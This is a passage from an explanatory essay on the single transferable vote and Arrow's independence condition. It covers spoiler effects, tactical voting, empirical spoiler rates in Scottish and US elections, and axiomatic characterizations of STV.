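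Without x, the ten ballots start with w, who then has 50 votes and a surplus of 16. Each of the 50 ballots transfers at 16/50 = 0.32 of a vote. The 40 that name z next add 12.8 votes, which takes z to 37.8, and z wins the second seat instead of y. So x, the first candidate eliminated, is a spoiler. When x stands, the ten ballots stay with x until w's surplus has been transferred, so those voters help elect y without any part of their votes being used for w's quota.

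Meek's method prevents this. When x is excluded, the computer recounts x's ballots as though x had never stood, so the ten ballots pass through w, who keeps part of each one. Candidate z then wins whether or not x stands. More generally, the first candidate excluded under Meek's method cannot be a spoiler, but one who lasts longer can be, as candidate a is in the 151-voter election.

A loser can also affect the quota when some voters rank only that loser. Suppose 123 voters fill two seats. Of these, 50 rank w then y, 15 rank y then z, 28 rank only z, and 30 rank only x. The quota is 42, so w is elected with a surplus of 8. The surplus transfers to y, who then has 23 votes, behind z with 28 and x with 30. y is eliminated, and the 15 ballots that rank z second bring z to 43, which wins z the second seat.

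If we delete x, 30 ballots become blank, which leaves 93 valid votes and lowers the quota from 42 to 32. Candidate w's surplus is now 18, and its transfer raises y to 33 votes, enough for the second seat. Had the quota stayed at 42, y would still have been last and z would still have won, so the change in the quota accounts for the whole difference. Meek's quota falls when ballots run out, but this does not prevent the violation here, because x's ballots have not run out when y is eliminated. Meek's quota is then 41 with x in the count and 31 without, and the winners are the same as under the fixed quota.

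The same mechanism is at work in Woodall's two-seat example, in which 24 new votes for d cost d a seat.

### Is independence a reasonable demand?

Arrow's example of a dead candidate is still the most vivid argument for independence, but it supports less than he wanted. Holliday and Pacuit observe that it shows at most that officials should strike out the name and apply the rule to the remaining candidates, which an STV returning officer can do. If a dies between the poll and the count, the officer deletes a and c wins, just as c would have won had a died before polling day. But if a survives, b wins even though a loses, and the 71 voters who prefer c have a fair complaint.

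Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, accepts that independence has the desirable effect of ruling out spoilers. John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn defend it on other grounds. They proved in 2014 that Arrow's condition is equivalent to requiring that when a single voter swaps two neighbouring candidates on one ballot, the collective order may change only between those two. STV fails this requirement. When voters in the 100-voter election swap a and c one at a time, the second or third swap, depending on the tie-break, changes the winner from b to c, although no voter has changed the order of b and c.

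However, Patty and Penn do not find independence compelling for elections, though they think it suits decisions that weigh several criteria. Critics of independence argue that at least three kinds of information about third candidates can be relevant.

Holliday and Pacuit use majority cycles to argue against independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose three voters submit abc, bac and cab. Majorities prefer a to b, a to c and b to c, so it is reasonable to rank a above b. If the second voter now swaps a and c and votes bca, the majorities form a cycle. A rule that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally cannot rank a above b on these ballots without also ranking b above c and c above a, which would be circular. The rule can therefore no longer rank a above b, although no voter has changed their order of a and b. This seems to me a sound objection to Arrow's condition as a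 universal requirement.

Any single-winner rule that follows the majority between two candidates also violates the removal form when majority preferences among three candidates form a cycle. Whoever wins, a majority prefers one of the losers to the winner, and that loser wins if the third candidate is removed. So no such rule can avoid spoilers entirely.

Maskin objects that independence makes a rule insensitive to how strongly voters feel, although a ranking contains some evidence of this. If a voter's values for three candidates are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected values of the first, second and third choices are ¾, ½ and ¼. The expected gap between b and c is therefore ½ for a voter who ranks a between them and ¼ for a voter who ranks them next to each other. Adding up these expected values across voters orders the candidates as the Borda count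 does, which gives Borda's defenders one reason to reject independence. Maskin proposes a weaker condition that lets a rule use this evidence.

The third kind of information is how A and B fare against other candidates. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) argues that these results are relevant to the ranking of A and B, but that contests between two other candidates are not. Sports leagues rank their teams in this way.

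None of these arguments justifies STV's violation in the 100-voter election. There is no cycle before or after the 44 voters move a, because c beats both rivals each time. Nobody ranks a between b and c on either set of ballots, so the evidence of how strongly voters prefer one to the other is also unchanged. In a Borda count with 2, 1 and 0 points, c leads b by 127 to 85 before the change and by 171 to 129 after it, a gap of 42 both times. Candidates b and c also do equally well against a, each winning by 56 to 44 before the change and by 100 to 0 after it.

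The number of voters who put c first does change, from 27 to 71. Someone who thinks a representative should be the favourite of many voters could regard that as relevant. But b has only 29 first preferences on both sets of ballots, so defending the original result on this ground means letting b's original lead of two first preferences over c outweigh a majority of 42 for c over b.

Independence can also rule out information about fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey, in which Ann has ten apples and two oranges, Bob has three apples and eleven oranges, and the choice is whether Bob should give Ann one apple and one orange. Ann prefers the transfer and Bob opposes it, so their preferences between the two options cancel out. We might ask whether either would rather have the other's basket, but independence forbids this because it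 involves their preferences about further options, in which the baskets are swapped.

A similar point applies when an election fills several seats. In the 151-voter election, 80 voters prefer b to c and 71 prefer c to b, but 51 of those 80 rank w first, and w already represents them. Sharing seats in proportion to support requires this information, which appears only in how voters rank w. Arrow's condition, applied to individual candidates, would exclude it. This argument justifies taking account of w, who wins a seat, but not the influence of a, who does not. It therefore counts against Arrow's form of independence more than against the removal form.

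### Tactical voting

Independence is also connected with tactical voting, in which people misreport their preferences to get a better result. If a rule always picks one winner and is immune to tactical voting, the winner cannot change from b to c unless somebody changes how they rank b against c.

Suppose a voting rule is immune to strategic voting. If one voter changes their ballot and the winner changes from x to y, the voter must have ranked x above y on the old ballot, or they would have gained by the change. They must rank y above x on the new ballot, or they would gain by changing back. So a winner can lose only if the new winner overtakes them on somebody's ballot.

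Suppose that b wins on one set of ballots and c on another, although every voter orders b and c the same way on both. If we move b and c into the top two places on every ballot, keeping their order, no candidate overtakes the winner, so b still wins on the first set and c on the second. The two sets now differ only in how voters order the other candidates. Reordering those candidates to make the first set identical to the second lets none of them overtake b, so b must also win on the second set, which contradicts c winning there.

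STV's violation of independence therefore guarantees that some voters can gain by voting tactically. In the 100-voter election, these are the 44 supporters of a, whose sincere ranking is acb. If they all vote sincerely, their last choice, b, wins, but if three of them put c first, c wins.

In the 99-voter election, some voters can use a tactic that works only when there are several seats. Suppose the ten voters who put x first really rank the candidates wyzx. If they vote sincerely, w and z win. If they instead put x first, who cannot win, then w and y are elected, which they prefer. Meek's method prevents this tactic because their ballots still pass through w.

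Tactical voting is not a reason to single out STV, however. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that a voter can sometimes gain by voting tactically under any rule that picks one winner from any set of rankings, unless the rule has a dictator or at most two candidates can ever win. Every serious alternative to single-seat STV that uses rankings is open to tactical voting too, so the rules have to be compared on how often it helps the voter and how hard it is to do.

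John Bartholdi and James Orlin argued in *Single Transferable Vote Resists Strategic Voting* (1991) that strategic voting is unusually hard under STV, even for a voter who knows every other ballot. Deciding whether such a voter can cast a ballot that elects a particular candidate is NP-complete, including when there is only one seat, so no known method is fast in every case.

The protection is weak when there are few candidates, because the difficulty depends on having many. With five candidates there are only 120 complete rankings, and a computer can run the count with each one. In the 100-voter election, a supporter of a who trusts the polls doesn't need a computer, only to notice that a would lose to b in the last round and that c would beat b.

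## How often does the violation change who is elected?

Most of the examples in this account of a losing candidate changing an STV result are invented. Real cases can be counted in Scotland, where councils have used STV since 2007 and many publish every ranking that voters cast. In *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*, Brubach, Jones and colleagues (2026) applied the removal test to these ballots. They took 999 elections that filled 3,473 seats, removed each of the 4,006 losing candidates in turn, and recounted the votes each time. Every election had at least two more candidates than seats, because removing the only loser would leave just the original winners.

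Under the Scottish count, which transfers a fraction of every ballot paper, 49 of the 999 elections (4.9%) had a spoiler. Under Meek's method, 24 did (2.4%). Removing a losing candidate never changed more than one winner under either count. Under the Scottish count, 49 of the 3,473 winners (1.4%) would have lost if a particular loser had not stood. Nine elections had more than one spoiler, which brought the total to 66.

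The candidate with the fewest first preferences was a spoiler in nine elections under the Scottish count and in one under Meek's method. This fits the earlier result that the first candidate eliminated under Meek's method cannot be a spoiler. The one Meek case is possible because a surplus transfer can lift the candidate with the fewest first preferences above another candidate before anyone is eliminated.

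### The same ballots under other rules

Brubach and colleagues ran the test on other rules too. Bloc voting elects the k candidates whom the most voters place in their top k. The single non-transferable vote elects the k candidates with the most first preferences. Sequential ranked-choice voting fills one seat by single-seat STV, removes the winner, and repeats the process for the next seat. Under the expanding approvals rule, each voter supports only their first choice at the start, then their top two, and so on. A candidate who collects a quota of support wins a seat, and the votes of that candidate's supporters then count for less.

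Brubach and colleagues added two rules because both resist spoilers unusually well. Top-k instant runoff repeatedly excludes the last-placed candidate until k remain, with no quota or surpluses. The minimax Condorcet committee rule elects k candidates who each beat every outsider head to head. If no such committee exists, it finds the smallest larger committee that meets this condition and elects the k members whose worst head-to-head results are best.

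Scottish voters often rank only about three candidates, so three of the rules need a convention for short ballots. The "optimistic" version of the Borda count gives every unlisted candidate the points for the next free place, and the "pessimistic" version gives them none. The Chamberlin–Courant and expanding approvals rules have similar pairs of versions.

| Rule | Type | Elections with a spoiler | Spoilers in all | Elections where the candidate with fewest first preferences is a spoiler |
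|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax Condorcet committee | Majoritarian | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Top-k instant runoff | Semi-proportional | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| STV, Meek's method | Proportional | 24 | 24 | 1 |
| Sequential ranked-choice voting | Majoritarian | 27 | 27 | 1 |
| k-Borda, pessimistic | Majoritarian | 44 | 68 | 18 |
| STV, Scottish count | Proportional | 49 | 66 | 9 |
| Chamberlin–Courant, pessimistic | Proportional | 64 | 120 | 47 |
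| Bloc voting | Majoritarian | 66 | 116 | 36 |
| Chamberlin–Courant, optimistic | Proportional | 102 | 171 | 49 |
| Single non-transferable vote | Semi-proportional | 105 | 159 | 27 |
| Expanding approvals, pessimistic | Proportional | 125 | 239 | 52 |
| k-Borda, optimistic | Majoritarian | 165 | 224 | 65 |
| Expanding approvals, optimistic | Proportional | 215 | 386 | 81 |

Both proportional and majoritarian rules appear at each end of the table. Brubach and colleagues conclude that STV has fewer spoilers than every rule except the two they added. Their figures support this for Meek's method but not for the Scottish count, which also has more spoilers than sequential ranked-choice voting and the pessimistic Borda count.

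The Condorcet committee rule does well because deleting a loser does not alter any other head-to-head result. If k candidates beat all the rest, they still do so after the deletion, so a spoiler can appear only when no such committee exists. Top-k instant runoff has spoilers in 6 elections and the Scottish count has them in 49, which suggests that most Scottish spoilers arise from the quota and the surplus transfers, which top-k instant runoff lacks. Top-k instant runoff does not guarantee proportionality, although every committee it picks from these ballots satisfies proportionality for solid coalitions.

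### Edinburgh and Highland

In 2022, ten candidates stood for four seats in Ward 5 of Edinburgh. Each of the six losers was a spoiler, meaning that recounting the ballots without that candidate changes who is elected. The table gives the actual count and two of the recounts.

| | All ten stand | Without Herring | Without Wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | 2,684 | 2,677 | 2,681 |
| Osler's first preferences | 3,117 | 3,168 | 4,447 |
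| Nicolson's votes on reaching the quota | 2,936.8 | 2,678.1 | 2,756.1 |
| Bandel's final total | 2,383.7 | 2,336.0 | 2,108.4 |
| Closest rival's final total | Wood, 2,337.8 | Wood, 2,382.5 | Munro-Brian, 2,218.0 |
| Last seat | Bandel | Wood | Munro-Brian |

In the actual count, Nicolson of the Scottish National Party (SNP) had 2,683.4 votes, 0.6 short of the quota, when the Labour candidate Munro-Brian was eliminated. Transfers from Munro-Brian took Nicolson well past the quota. Nicolson's surplus of about 253 votes was then transferred, with 158 going to Bandel, a Green, and only 28 to Wood, a Liberal Democrat. Bandel won the last seat by 46 votes.

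Without the Conservative Herring, Nicolson exceeds the quota earlier, by about one vote. Elected candidates receive no more transfers under the Scottish count, so Nicolson never builds up the large surplus that had helped Bandel, and Wood wins. Deleting any other loser except Wood has the same effect, even if that loser is McNamara, who had only 17 of the 13,416 first preferences.

Deleting Wood works differently because it gives Osler, the other Liberal Democrat, an initial surplus of 1,766 votes, more of which goes to Munro-Brian than to Bandel. In a single-seat count, by contrast, the losers cannot all be spoilers.

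The count in Highland's Ward 7 in 2012 was even closer. Before the last exclusion, Rattray, a Liberal Democrat, had 547.96 votes and Fletcher of the SNP had 547.95. Fletcher was eliminated, and Rattray took the fourth seat with 630.98 votes, below the quota of 651. If Rous, a Conservative with 65 first preferences, had not stood, Fletcher would have won the seat, giving the SNP two councillors in the ward. Brubach and colleagues regard either result as reasonable, since the ballots do not show clearly whether the Liberal Democrats deserved one seat or the SNP two.

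### Close finishes, quotas and split votes

Brubach and colleagues examined all 66 cases under the Scottish count and found no single explanation. In five, the candidate who gained the seat belonged to the same party as the candidate who lost it. In 27 of the other 61, the two candidates were the only ones left in the last round, competing for one seat, and were less than a percentage point apart. With a margin of less than two points, the number rises to 33.

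They then recounted each election without the spoiler but kept the original quota. In 15 of the 66 cases, the winners no longer changed, so the drop in the quota after the deletion explains those cases but not the other 51.

The popular explanation is vote-splitting, in which a spoiler draws votes from a similar candidate who would otherwise have won. Brubach and colleagues tested this by checking whether voters who ranked the spoiler first preferred the actual winner or the candidate who would have won without the spoiler. In 61% of the Scottish cases they preferred the candidate who would have won, as vote-splitting would predict. In the other 39% they preferred the actual winner, so the spoiler's candidacy helped the spoiler's own supporters. Under Meek's method, 92% of the cases fit vote-splitting.

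Even so, only one of the study's 66 spoilers, in Aberdeenshire's Ward 18 in 2012, was "strongly similar" to the candidate they kept out, meaning that the supporters of each preferred the other to everyone else. Brubach and colleagues also say that spoilers are generally not fringe candidates. That is true on average, but McNamara and Rous are clear exceptions.

### Are the results less proportional?

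A party that drops from two seats to one because a minor candidate stood has lost half its representation in the ward. Whether its voters have also lost something that proportionality guarantees is a separate matter, which Brubach and colleagues tested with three conditions:

- Proportionality for solid coalitions, which STV always meets.
- Local stability: no group of at least a quota of voters agrees in preferring some unelected candidate to every member of the committee.
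- Rank-EJR+: if a group with ℓ quotas of voters all place the same unelected candidate in their top r, at least one of them must have ℓ winners in their top r.

The three conditions each have a version with Hare's quota and one with Droop's, which makes six tests. For each of the 66 cases, they checked the actual winners and the winners without the spoiler against both the full ballots and the ballots with the spoiler deleted. Every committee passed all six tests on both sets of ballots.

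The result carries some weight because in most of these elections fewer than half of the possible committees satisfy local stability. Solid coalitions with Hare's quota is a weak condition, and in 21 of the elections every possible committee satisfies it. The evidence supports only the conclusion that in these wards several committees were acceptable by the usual standards of proportionality, and that a minor candidate's presence sometimes determined which of them took office. A candidate who missed a seat for that reason can still complain, although no large group of voters went without the representation that these conditions require.

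### Adding copies of candidates

In another experiment, Brubach and colleagues added candidates instead of deleting them. They cloned one candidate at a time, inserting the clone just below the original on every ballot that listed the original. Two variants put the clone just above the original on some ballots, a tenth in one variant and half in the other.

Under both versions of STV, copying a loser did not change the winners in any of the 999 elections, and copying a winner never made that winner lose the seat. Under the single non-transferable vote, by contrast, a winner and the clone both lost in 793 elections when the clone took half of the ballots. Under the optimistic Borda count, placing a clone directly below a loser gave that loser a seat in 770 elections, so parties would have a reason to nominate extra weak candidates.

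Copying a winner also changed STV results because the clone often won a seat too. When the clone took half of the ballots, it won a seat in 259 elections under the Scottish count and 320 under Meek's. Parties do not nominate a candidate for every seat in these wards, and some have more votes than their candidates need. In 32 elections, a party's only candidate had more than 1.75 quotas of first preferences. A similar second candidate would have had a strong claim to a seat, so proportionality favours the change. The cases in which the clone lost but a different winner changed are more awkward, and the same variant produced 36 of them under the Scottish count and 11 under Meek's.

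### Burlington and Alaska

The evidence on single-seat STV comes mainly from the United States. Jennifer Wilson and David McCune found in a 2023 study that 2 of 170 American elections had a spoiler. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, examined 182 elections in which nobody had a majority of first preferences, 147 of them also in the earlier study, and found spoilers in three (1.6%). At least 100 other American elections were won with a majority of first preferences, and including them would lower the rate.

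The first of the three is the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. These are the ballots once only the last three candidates remain:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,043 | Kiss | Montroll | Wright |
| 371 | Kiss | Wright | Montroll |
| 568 | Kiss | – | – |
| 1,332 | Montroll | Kiss | Wright |
| 767 | Montroll | Wright | Kiss |
| 455 | Montroll | – | – |
| 495 | Wright | Kiss | Montroll |
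| 1,513 | Wright | Montroll | Kiss |
| 1,289 | Wright | – | – |

Wright led with 3,297 votes, ahead of Kiss with 2,982 and Montroll with 2,554. Montroll was eliminated, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. But Montroll would have beaten both rivals head to head, Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668. Removing Wright makes Montroll the winner, so Wright was a spoiler. FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting, lists this claim among misleading examples in *Defining the spoiler effect*. Wright was not a fringe candidate, but the claim follows from the vote counts under the definition used here.

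STV also violates Arrow's own form of independence on the Burlington ballots. If the 2,008 Wright supporters who named a second choice moved Wright to the bottom, Wright would have 1,289 votes and be eliminated first. Montroll would then beat Kiss by the same 4,067 to 3,477, although no voter would have changed how they rank Kiss and Montroll.

In Alaska's August 2022 special election for its US House seat, the Democrat Mary Peltola received 75,799 first preferences, the Republican Sarah Palin 58,973 and the Republican Nick Begich 53,810 (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022, *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*). Begich was eliminated, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. Head to head, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. Palin would have lost to either rival, but if she had not run, Begich would have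 won the seat. Of the Palin voters, 34,049 ranked Begich second, and STV never counted those second preferences because Palin stayed in until the last round.

In the third case, a 2021 council election in Minneapolis, the majorities form a cycle. Worlobah won, but without Arab in the race Gordon would have beaten Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635. Arab beat Gordon head to head, and Worlobah beat Arab. As the previous section explained, any rule that follows the majority between two candidates has a spoiler in such a cycle. A Condorcet rule would therefore have avoided the failure only in Burlington and Alaska.

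### Portland's first STV election

In November 2024, Portland, Oregon, elected 12 councillors by STV, three from each of four districts, from 98 named candidates. Clelland, Duchin and McCune (2025), in *Study of the 2024 STV City Council Election in Portland, Oregon*, recounted the ballots under other rules instead of deleting candidates. In every district, plurality, bloc voting, the Borda count and a Condorcet method each elected either the same three people as STV or two of those three.

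Their figures also bear on vote-splitting. In District 2, Michelle DePass and Tiffani Penson had little shared support to split, although both are Black women and both were among the last three candidates eliminated. Of DePass's 8,293 votes, 1,447 went to Penson and 3,280 to Sameer Kanal. In District 4, Mitch Green collected most of the votes of similar candidates as they were eliminated, and won a seat that the Borda count would have given to somebody else.

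*Simpler Than You Think* (2026) covers these four contests and 106 single-seat ones, and calculates the fewest extra ballots each trailing candidate would need to win. In Portland, within the range the calculation could cover, no other method, including adding ballots to support a spoiler, needed fewer ballots than adding ones that ranked the trailing candidate first. This is evidence about one tactic, and it doesn't show how many of Portland's losers were spoilers.

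### Losing by gaining support

Failures of positive association are also uncommon. McCune and Graham-Squire (2023), in *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*, searched 1,079 Scottish elections, 30 of them for a single seat. In 23 elections (2.1%), raising a winner on some ballots would have made that winner lose. In 17, lowering a loser would have made that loser win. In 39 (3.6%), if some voters had stayed at home, a candidate they preferred would have replaced one of the winners. Including the nine failures of committee monotonicity already mentioned, 62 elections had at least one anomaly.

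These figures are minimums because the search could miss some cases, although McCune and Graham-Squire also went through all the counts by hand. They found all three of the anomalies that depend on changing or removing ballots in both the Edinburgh and Highland elections described above. In the American survey, the rates were 1.6% for raising a winner, 1.1% for lowering a loser and 0.5% for staying at home. Rates are far higher in theoretical models of close three-way contests. McCune and Graham-Squire report estimates from 10% to 51% for raising a winner when each of the leading three candidates has over a quarter of the vote.

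A single ballot can change who is elected. In Shetland's Ward 7 in 2017, Campbell reached the quota of 299 exactly, and Westlake later beat Valente to the last seat. If one ballot that ranked Campbell first, Valente second and Westlake fifth were removed, Campbell would reach the quota a round later, and Valente would finish ahead of Westlake by 270.34 to 270.22. The voter who cast that ballot preferred Valente to Westlake, so would have got a better result by not voting.

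### What the counts can measure

The Shetland ward had five candidates for four seats, so it could not have had a spoiler. The removal test therefore misses some elections in which voters' opinions of third candidates matter. One was Aberdeenshire's Ward 9 in 2017, where Morgan was the only loser among five candidates. If 17 voters who ranked Morgan first and Davidson second had swapped the two, Davidson would have reached the quota in the first round. That would have redirected a later surplus, and Morgan would have won a seat in place of Kahanov-Kloppert. None of the 17 would have changed their order of Morgan and Kahanov-Kloppert, so this violates Arrow's own form of independence, even though the removal form cannot fail in this election.

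Counting violations of Arrow's own form would not give a useful rate, because almost any election can be made to fail it. Suppose that 70 of 100 voters prefer w to l, the other 30 prefer l to w, and all of them rank x last. Candidate w wins at once. Now let 48 of the 70 move x to the top and leave w above l. First preferences are 48 for x, 30 for l and 22 for w, so w is eliminated, the 22 ballots pass to l, and l beats x by 52 to 48. The same kind of change works in a single-seat election with three or more candidates whenever more than a quarter of the voters prefer some loser to the winner. Removing a candidate is a change that can really happen, so it is useful to know how often spoilers occur.

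The comparison between rules is less secure than the figures for STV. The Scottish voters all knew that their ballots would be counted by STV, and the parties chose how many candidates to nominate with STV in mind. Under bloc voting, a party would have good reason to nominate a candidate for every seat, and voters would have different reasons for choosing whom to rank. The low figure for sequential ranked-choice voting also comes from ballots cast for STV. Brubach and colleagues say that their results apply best to proportional rules, where the incentives are similar.

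Even for STV, each recount assumes that the same people would have voted and ranked the remaining candidates in the same order. But if a candidate never stands, there is no campaign for them either, and their supporters can be left with nobody they want to vote for. Alaska offers a rare check on how voters react to a result like this, because the same three candidates stood again in November 2022, with a minor fourth. Palin's voters had seen that voting for her could keep Begich out, but she still finished about 5,000 votes ahead of him. Peltola had gained support and would this time have beaten each rival head to head, and the election had no spoiler.

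## Which weaker forms of independence does STV satisfy?

Spoilers are uncommon under STV, but no version of it rules them out. Theorists have therefore proposed weaker conditions, each protecting the result against one kind of irrelevant change. Single-seat STV satisfies several of them, and multi-seat STV satisfies fewer.

### Deleting the last candidate or the first

A rule that ranks the candidates is independent at the bottom if deleting the candidate it ranks last leaves the order of the others unchanged. Single-seat STV, with candidates ranked in reverse order of exclusion, meets this condition because, after the first exclusion, the count continues as if the excluded candidate had never stood. For example, the 100 ballots counted earlier (44 acb, 29 bca and 27 cba) give the ranking b, a, c, and deleting c leaves b ahead of a.

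Independence at the top is the same condition applied to the candidate ranked first. STV fails it because the ranking puts a ahead of c, but c wins if b withdraws. Lederer's *Characterizations of Sequential Scoring Rules in Rank Aggregation* gives hiring committees as a case where this matters, since the top applicant may turn out to be unavailable.

Removing each winner and counting again instead gives the ranking b, c, a. This method is independent at the top, but it fails the bottom condition, because c beats b by 71 to 29 once a is removed. Independence at the top forces the order b, c, a on these ballots, so no way of ranking the losers satisfies both conditions while keeping the STV winner first.

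Kemeny's rule satisfies both conditions. In the 100-voter example, it ranks the candidates c, b, a, which agrees with all three majorities, and deleting any candidate leaves the order of the others unchanged. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters, 2022) restates H. Peyton Young's 1988 theorem that Kemeny's is the only rule that meets both conditions, treats voters alike and candidates alike, copies a unanimous ranking, and satisfies reinforcement. Reinforcement means that if two groups of voters have some winning rankings in common, the combined electorate chooses exactly those.

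Any rule that eliminates candidates one at a time and recounts is independent at the bottom, whatever criterion it uses to eliminate them. Coombs's rule eliminates the candidate whom the most voters rank last, and Baldwin's rule eliminates the one with the lowest Borda total. *Note on an Axiomatization of the Baldwin Rule* (2026) uses this condition and four others to characterize Baldwin's rule.

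With several seats, the nearest equivalent is that deleting the first candidate excluded should leave the winners unchanged. Meek's method meets this condition, but the usual fractional count fails it in the 99-voter election. A similar condition for winners is that deleting one of them, together with one seat, should leave the other winners elected. The 100-voter election fails this condition. The voters elect a and c to two seats, but if c and one seat are removed, b beats a by 56 to 44 and a is no longer elected.

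### Clones and a single seat

In 1934 Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary for governor of Oregon to Joe Dunne, then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes to Zimmerman's 95,519 and Dunne's 86,923. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) uses this election to show how similar candidates can cause each other to lose.

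Tideman proposed independence of clones in 1987. Candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, in any order. A rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes whether a given candidate outside the group wins, or whether one of the remaining clones wins in place of the group.

Single-seat STV satisfies independence of clones. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer (2014) set out the argument in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*. Suppose several clones replace x. They share x's first preferences, and every other candidate has the same total as before, so the candidate with the fewest votes is either a clone or the one who would have been eliminated anyway. When a clone is eliminated while others remain, all its votes pass to them. The last remaining clone therefore has every vote that x would have had, and the count continues as it would have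 with x.

In the 100-voter election, suppose 23 of the 44 supporters of a vote aa′cb and the other 21 vote a′acb, while everyone else ranks a and a′ next to each other. First preferences are 29 for b, 27 for c, 23 for a and 21 for a′. STV eliminates a′, whose votes transfer to a and bring it back to 44, and b wins as before. Under plurality, a wins the original election with 44 votes, but b wins the new one with 29.

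If ballots may contain ties, independence of clones depends on how we count the ties. When we split each vote equally, a ballot that ties a and c for first place gives c half a vote, but only a third once a clone a′ of a joins the tie, and this can get c eliminated. *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* (2024) instead gives a full vote to every candidate at the top of a ballot, and proves that this version is independent of clones.

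### Clones and several seats

Woodall split Tideman's condition into three parts so that it would make sense in elections with more than one seat. Suppose a set of clones replaces x on every ballot.

- Clone-in: if x would have won a seat, at least one of the clones should win one.
- Clone-no-help: no other candidate should gain a seat from the change.
- Clone-no-harm: no other candidate should lose a seat through it.

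Woodall was fairly sure that STV satisfies clone-in but had no formal proof. With a fixed quota and fractional transfers, the single-seat argument gives most of a proof. Until a clone wins a seat, the clones pass votes only to each other. If x would have reached the quota, the clones together reach at least a quota, and the last remaining clone cannot be eliminated while holding it. If x would have won a seat without a quota, the count with x and the count with the clones proceed in parallel to the end.

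STV fails the other two parts, as Woodall showed with 60 ballots and two seats:

| Voters | Ballot with x alone | Ballot with x and x′ |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | x a | x x′ a |
| 11 | x a | x′ x a |
| 10 | a b c | a b c |
| 12 | b c | b c |
| 14 | c | c |
| Winners | x and c | x and b |

The Droop quota is 21. When x stands alone, x has 24 votes and passes a surplus of 3 to a, who rises to 13. Then b is last with 12 and goes out, and c wins with 26. When x and its clone x′ both stand, neither reaches the quota, so a receives no surplus. Now a goes out first with 10 votes, which all go to b, who wins a seat with 22. Then x′ goes out and x wins. Cloning x has therefore given b the seat that c would have won.

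Clone-no-harm contradicts proportionality, so STV's failure to satisfy it is not a defect. Suppose x and y are the only candidates for two seats, with 70 votes for x and 30 for y, so both must win. Now replace x with two clones, x and x′, with 35 voters ranking them xx′ and 35 ranking them x′x. These 70 voters make up two Droop quotas of 34, so proportionality gives both seats to the clones and y loses. Woodall thought clone-no-help sensible even with several seats, so STV's failure to satisfy it is harder to excuse.

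STV satisfies the full condition again when winners do not compete for a fixed number of places. In *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds* (2025), voters rank parties, and STV eliminates the smallest party until all those left reach the threshold for entering parliament. Suppose the threshold is 7 votes, and 6 voters choose a, 4 rank c′ above c above a, and 3 rank c above c′ above a. STV eliminates c, whose votes bring c′ to 7, and then eliminates a, which has 6, so only c′ enters. Without c′, party c has 7 votes and is the only party to enter, so a is excluded in both cases.

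### The conditions that single out single-seat STV

Freeman and colleagues proved that independence at the bottom and independence of clones, with some further conditions, pick out single-seat STV from all rules that turn strict rankings into a collective ranking. Their rules may return several tied rankings. STV returns every ranking that some way of breaking ties could produce: from two ballots abc, one bca and one cab, it returns abc, acb and cab. In the version that Boehmer and colleagues give, the theorem has seven conditions:

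- Anonymity: exchanging ballots between voters changes nothing.
- Neutrality: renaming the candidates on every ballot renames them in the same way in the result.
- Unanimity: if every voter submits the same ranking, the rule returns it.
- Continuity: if we copy one electorate often enough, adding another can only break ties in the first one's result.
- Independence at the bottom, with the same demand for each candidate who could come last when there are ties.
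- Reinforcement at the bottom: if some candidates could come last in each of two separate electorates, exactly those candidates could come last when the electorates combine.
- Independence of clones: replacing a candidate by clones leaves the ranking unchanged if we keep only the highest-placed clone.

The unanimity condition as Boehmer and colleagues state it needs a correction. They require that when all voters submit the same ranking, the rule returns only that ranking. STV fails this, because if everyone votes zxy, x and y tie for last place and STV returns both zxy and zyx. The original theorem requires only that the shared ranking be among those returned. It also requires the rule to return a single ranking on at least one profile, which excludes a rule that always returns every ranking.

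Reinforcement at the bottom does not guarantee that a candidate who wins in two separate districts also wins when they are combined. Woodall gives an example from David Hill in which one district votes 6 ab, 4 bc and 3 cb, and another votes 3 ab, 4 bc and 6 cb. Candidate b wins in both. When the districts are combined, b has the fewest first preferences, 8 against 9 for each rival, and c wins. The condition allows this because c came last in the first district and a in the second.

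| Rule | Independent at the top? | Independent at the bottom? | Reinforcement at the bottom? | Independent of clones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Plurality | No | No | Yes | No |
| Borda | No | No | Yes | No |
| Coombs | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Baldwin | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Single-seat STV | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The proof begins with independence at the bottom, which means that the candidate the rule puts last on each profile determines the whole rule. By a theorem that John Smith and Young proved in the 1970s, anonymity, neutrality, continuity and reinforcement then imply that the rule chooses the last candidate by points. Each place on a ballot earns a set number of points, and the candidate with the lowest total is eliminated.

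Independence of clones restricts how many points each place on a ballot can earn. Suppose the ballots are acbd and bdac, so that c and d each have one second place and one fourth. Cloning a turns the ballots into aa′cbd and bdaa′c, which give c a third place and a last place, and d a second and a last. If second and third place earned different points, cloning a would break the tie between c and d. Freeman and colleagues add ballots that leave c and d with the lowest scores, so that the clone changes who is eliminated first. All places between first and last must therefore earn the same points.

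That leaves special values for first and last place. Last place cannot carry a penalty, as it does under Coombs's rule, because clones could share it. It cannot carry a bonus either, because in an election with one voter, that voter's last choice would survive the first elimination, which violates unanimity. So only first place can count, which gives STV's rule of eliminating the candidate with the fewest first places.

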